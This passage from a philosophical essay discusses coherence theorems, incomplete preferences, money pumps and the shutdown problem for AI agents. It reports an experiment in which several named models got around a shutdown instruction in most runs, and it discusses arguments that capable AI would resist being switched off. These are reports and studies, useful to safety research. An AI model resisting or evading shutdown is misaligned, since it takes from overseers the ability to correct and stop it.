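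These objections matter less to developers than to philosophers. A developer who wants the 15 units can put the voucher in a locked account. Adding that option would invalidate a proof about rationality, but developers routinely change the options available to their systems.

We can also deny that the loss shows irrationality. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves" whose preferences may conflict. If two people share a voucher and each pays to exchange it for the one they like better, they waste money, but neither is irrational. The voucher holder on day 0 and the holder on day 10 might be like these two people. Most people would reply that a human being is plainly one agent on both days, but this is less clear for a language model.

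### Must capable agents become coherent?

Many AI safety researchers have argued that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory whatever its developers intend. An agent that violates them will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Developers work hard to make systems competent and discard those that waste resources, so the systems they keep should behave like expected utility maximisers. Some add that such systems would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

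Training applies some of this pressure, since an agent that undoes its own work within an episode can lose reward. But Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the "coherence theorems" the general argument relies on don't exist. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, states that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but it doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they depend on contestable assumptions, and even Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump for continuity.

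Thornley concentrates on completeness, which Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also require. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

An agent with a gap in its preferences seems open to exploitation. The owner of the egg might trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, without ever choosing something they liked less than what they gave up. Thornley's defence is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. The owner can still trade the egg for the album, but then won't accept the egg minus a dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never requires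 it to act against a preference.

In Gustafsson's stronger money pump, the owner is offered the egg minus $1, then the egg minus $2, then the album, and finally a choice between the full egg and the album minus $1. Accepting any offer ends the process. At the last stage the owner might pick the album minus $1, so it is safer to take the full album just before. The second stage is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the owner might pick either, so it is safer to accept the first offer and pay $1 to keep the egg.

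Thornley's policy blocks this pump too, because an owner who has refused the full album won't later take the cheaper one. Gustafsson replies that taking it then wouldn't be irrational, since the owner doesn't prefer the egg. That may be right about rationality, but it doesn't settle what AI systems will do, because a developer could still train an agent to follow Thornley's policy.

The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no such record unless someone supplies one, so it could accept the album on Monday and the cheaper egg on Thursday.

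### Do gaps close over time?

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them. We can picture such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose the billing agent's committee has one member who cares about speed and another who cares about maintainability. A coin toss will decide which of two changes becomes available. One improves speed by 3 and worsens maintainability by 1, and the other improves maintainability by 3 and worsens speed by 1. If each member vetoes the change that hurts it, neither change is made. If they agree before the toss to accept either change, each gains 1 on average. The agreement makes the committee behave more like an agent with complete preferences.

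In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) accepts that agents should take such gains but denies that they must lose the gaps in their preferences. Under Petersen's rule, an agent compares whole plans, including what it would do after each coin toss, and avoids any plan that was worse than another available one. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids both forced and accidental losses, even under uncertainty. In the example, the agent accepts either change because the plan to do so was better for both members from the start.

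Someone watching might think the agent had developed a preference for speed. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off towards one of them. Once the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference between the two. When an agent meets options it had never considered, the gaps in its preferences can close to some extent, but Petersen proves that, in the cases studied, some gaps remain however many choices the agent faces.

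How strongly competition pushes agents towards coherence also depends on whether anyone is exploiting them. To exploit an agent's odd preferences, a trader has to know about them, want to profit from them and control the goods involved. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system can usually lie to it instead, which works just as well on a perfect expected utility maximiser. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet companies survive in competitive markets. Full coherence also takes computation that a developer might prefer to use to make the system better at its job. Pressure to avoid waste should therefore remove the inconsistencies that often cause waste, and may leave the rest.

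### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to stop agents from resisting shutdown. His paper *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. His later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

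An agent's lack of preference between outcomes that take different numbers of steps must be a preferential gap rather than indifference. Suppose an agent collects coins and prefers two coins in five steps to one coin in five steps. If it were indifferent between each of these and one coin in two steps, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two five-step outcomes, and it would no longer prefer to collect more coins.

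Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the agent could spend a coin to cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%. Whether shutdown then came early or late, the agent would have one coin fewer than it could have had in that time. So it keeps the coin and doesn't interfere with the shutdown button.

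Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a POST agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would be richer if you hadn't paid, so you shouldn't pay. This argument ignores how paying affects your chance of going to jail, just as a POST agent ignores how its actions affect how long it will run. Thornley considers this the purpose of the design, but Thorstad objects to its drawbacks.

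Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds in 2026, as Thorstad reports. The training lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the lengths,

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

which is 1 if the agent picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins collected as a share of the most anyone could collect in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths the agent chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

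Two agents can have the same usefulness score even when one collects far fewer coins. Suppose the best possible result is 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one, and the agent can choose to extend the game. An ordinary agent always extends it and collects 10, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5. Both have a usefulness of 1. If the long game held 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would give up almost 500 on average. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

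How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the developer decides when the billing agent stops, a neutral agent can still prefer a single tax table to forty copies, because it ranks results within any given running time. If the agent has to decide whether the project needs another month, its neutrality gives it no reason to continue, even if the developer would want it to.

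Thorstad also questions how much shutdown resistance we should expect. The usual argument is that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, which makes survival an instrumental goal. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and something that helps one may hinder another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an argument by Alex Turner and colleagues, who studied what is best for an agent under most rearrangements of its values. We can infer little about what a particular agent will do from what most possible agents would do. The argument that AI will be time-inconsistent because most discount functions are has the same weakness.

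### What could hold a preference in a language model?

Expected utility theory assumes one agent whose preferences we can compare over time, but a language model offers several candidates. Suppose that on Monday the billing agent spends an extra hour putting the tax rates into a single table. On Thursday, in a new conversation with a slightly different prompt, the same model saves an hour by copying the rates back into forty places. Whether this is inconsistent depends on what holds the preference:

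| Possible holder | How long it lasts | Is Thursday's choice inconsistent with Monday's? |
|---|---|---|
| One computation, producing one token | A fraction of a second | No, because each computation makes only one choice |
| One conversation | Until the conversation ends | No, because two agents disagree |
| The weights | Until the developer retrains or retires the model | Yes, unless the preference depends on the prompt |
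| The trained character | Possibly through several models | Yes, if the model played the same character both times |

A single computation can't reverse its preference, but it also can't do much, since even renaming a variable usually takes several computations. It is more natural to attribute a preference to a conversation, because the model can reread its plan and the reasons for it. If the agent built the table and later took it apart in the same conversation, having learned nothing new, its preference would have reversed. Different preferences in two simultaneous conversations would be more like a disagreement between two engineers at the same company.

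The weights are the same in both conversations. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way when comparing them, much as a calculator has a procedure for producing sums rather than a stored list of them. On that account, weights could hold a preference even when the model isn't running. But a model's ranking can depend on which option comes first, whereas a calculator gives the same answer for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. We could remove the inconsistency by saying that the weights prefer a table under Monday's wording and copies under Thursday's, but the same approach would make any behaviour count as consistent, as in the example of liking bananas only at noon.

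Developers also train models to play a particular character, usually a helpful assistant with stated values. A character could outlast the weights if the next model plays it too, or disappear halfway through a conversation if a user asks the model to answer as a careless contractor. What we treat as having the preferences matters for more than consistency, because a model that identified with its weights might care about reward in conversations other than its own.

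Thursday's choice might also come from a gap in the agent's preferences between speed and maintainability, in which case neither choice went against a preference. A developer could test for this by cutting, say, five minutes from the time the table takes. If the agent had been indifferent, this small improvement should make it choose the table reliably. If its choice still varies, a gap is more likely, although a model that responds mainly to the wording of the prompt could produce the same result.

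The developer loses the same amount of money whichever of these answers is right. It paid for an hour's work on Monday, paid again on Thursday to undo it, and will pay engineers to find all forty copies in January. The developer exists on all these dates and wants the same thing throughout. So an agent can cost its developer money in the way a money pump does, even if no single holder of preferences in the model was ever inconsistent.

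### Rationality at a moment

Some philosophers think rationality concerns a person at a single moment rather than over a whole life. In 2015 Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss each defended time-slice rationality, the view that what you should believe or do now depends only on your present state of mind. What you believed or wanted last week matters only as evidence, much as another person's opinions would.

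Hedden argues for time-slice rationality partly from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine produced two exact copies of someone, it might be unclear which, if either, was the original. Yet each copy could work out what to believe without settling that question. People can't be copied this way, but a developer can copy a conversation at any point and continue it in two different ways. Time-slice rationality lets us assess each continuation without deciding which is the same agent as before.

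Hedden compares cases like the voucher trades to the prisoner's dilemma, where we don't infer from the bad joint outcome that either player was irrational. Gustafsson partly agrees. He argues that a rule forbidding a sequence of choices but none of the choices in it would give no guidance, because nobody can choose a whole sequence at once. If a sequence is irrational, there must be a fault in some single choice or in the agent's beliefs or preferences at some moment. The professor's circle is such a fault. The voucher holder has none, so on this view the trades are unfortunate but not irrational.

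Critics think the view leaves out too much. Abelard Podgorski objects that we also judge people by how they form and reconsider their attitudes over time. His objection is stronger for a language model if the relevant moment is a single computation. No single computation debugs a program, so a theory that judged only single computations couldn't assess whether the debugging was any good. Michael Bratman emphasises that agents with limited time can't reopen every question at every step, so they need fairly stable intentions to coordinate with other people and with themselves.

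A defender of time-slice rationality can explain some of this stability. Finishing a half-built tax table usually serves the agent's present aims, so the agent needs no loyalty to its past self. That explanation fails if the aims have changed, which is when a developer most needs the plan to survive. The developer then has to coordinate between agents, and can do so as companies do when staff change, with written specifications, handover notes and tests that fail if someone copies a tax rate.

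### Interpretation and role play

So far we have looked for a holder first and asked about its preferences afterwards. Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, reverses the order. A system has a belief or desire if attributing it is part of the best overall explanation of what the system does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots in a paper called *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

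An interpretationist could settle the billing case by checking which desires predict the model's choices. If one set predicts its choices on both Monday and Thursday, it makes sense to attribute those desires to something present on both days, such as the weights or the character. If every conversation needs its own set, the desires belong to the conversations. Persistence is then a matter of degree. The experiment that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader is useful evidence of this kind, because a desire to please the grader predicted how each copy's behaviour would change.

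Murray Shanahan and co-authors suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer just as well without settling on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

A model's stated preference could be like that object. Suppose a developer reruns Monday's conversation ten times from just before the decision, and the agent builds a table in seven runs and copies the rates in three. The reasons it gave on Monday for wanting a table would then describe one of two courses it might have taken. The result could differ for other decisions, since models sometimes choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

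The two views disagree about a model that plays the same part in every conversation, even under pressure. An interpretationist has good reason to say that the model has the desires it acts on. Someone who favours the role-play view can answer that the same model would play the opposite part if a user asked. This disagreement matters less for safety than it may seem, because, as Shanahan and co-authors warn, an agent playing a character who wants to survive could do real harm whether or not anything in the agent wants to survive.

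### Which concepts describe a trained agent?

Discounting describes the training process. The discount factor, gamma, and the end of the episode determine how much each later reward counts, and neither requires the model to have preferences. A discount rate fitted to a trained model's choices describes the trained policy only if it stays the same when the choices are reworded and also predicts new choices.

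Exploitation, as money-pump arguments define it, mostly doesn't apply to the training process or the trained policy. The training process has no preferences by which a trade could count as a loss, and a trained policy can lose only if it has a preference that is the same before and after the trades. A policy can have such a preference within a single conversation with a clear goal. Over longer periods, it is safer to measure the losses of the developer, whose wishes do persist.

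Commitment fits the trained policy better, though the policy may contain nothing like human resolve. A model that writes a plan and keeps rereading it tends to continue it, and it can do the same in its next conversation if someone has saved the plan in a file. Training can reinforce this as long as following the plan earns reward before the episode ends. McClennen asks whether an agent should keep to a plan it no longer favours. That question arises only if the agent has come to favour something else, and often the agent has instead lost access to the plan.

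The concept of instrumental goals applies to the training process in a limited sense, because training reinforces any step that makes later reward in the same episode more likely. Determining whether the trained policy has such goals requires evidence about the particular model. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how the model should let the shutdown happen.

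The models may have treated staying on as a means of finishing the problems, or may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. Neither explanation requires a wish to survive beyond the task. An agent that aims only to finish its current task can still have a reason to stop its developer from switching it off before it finishes.
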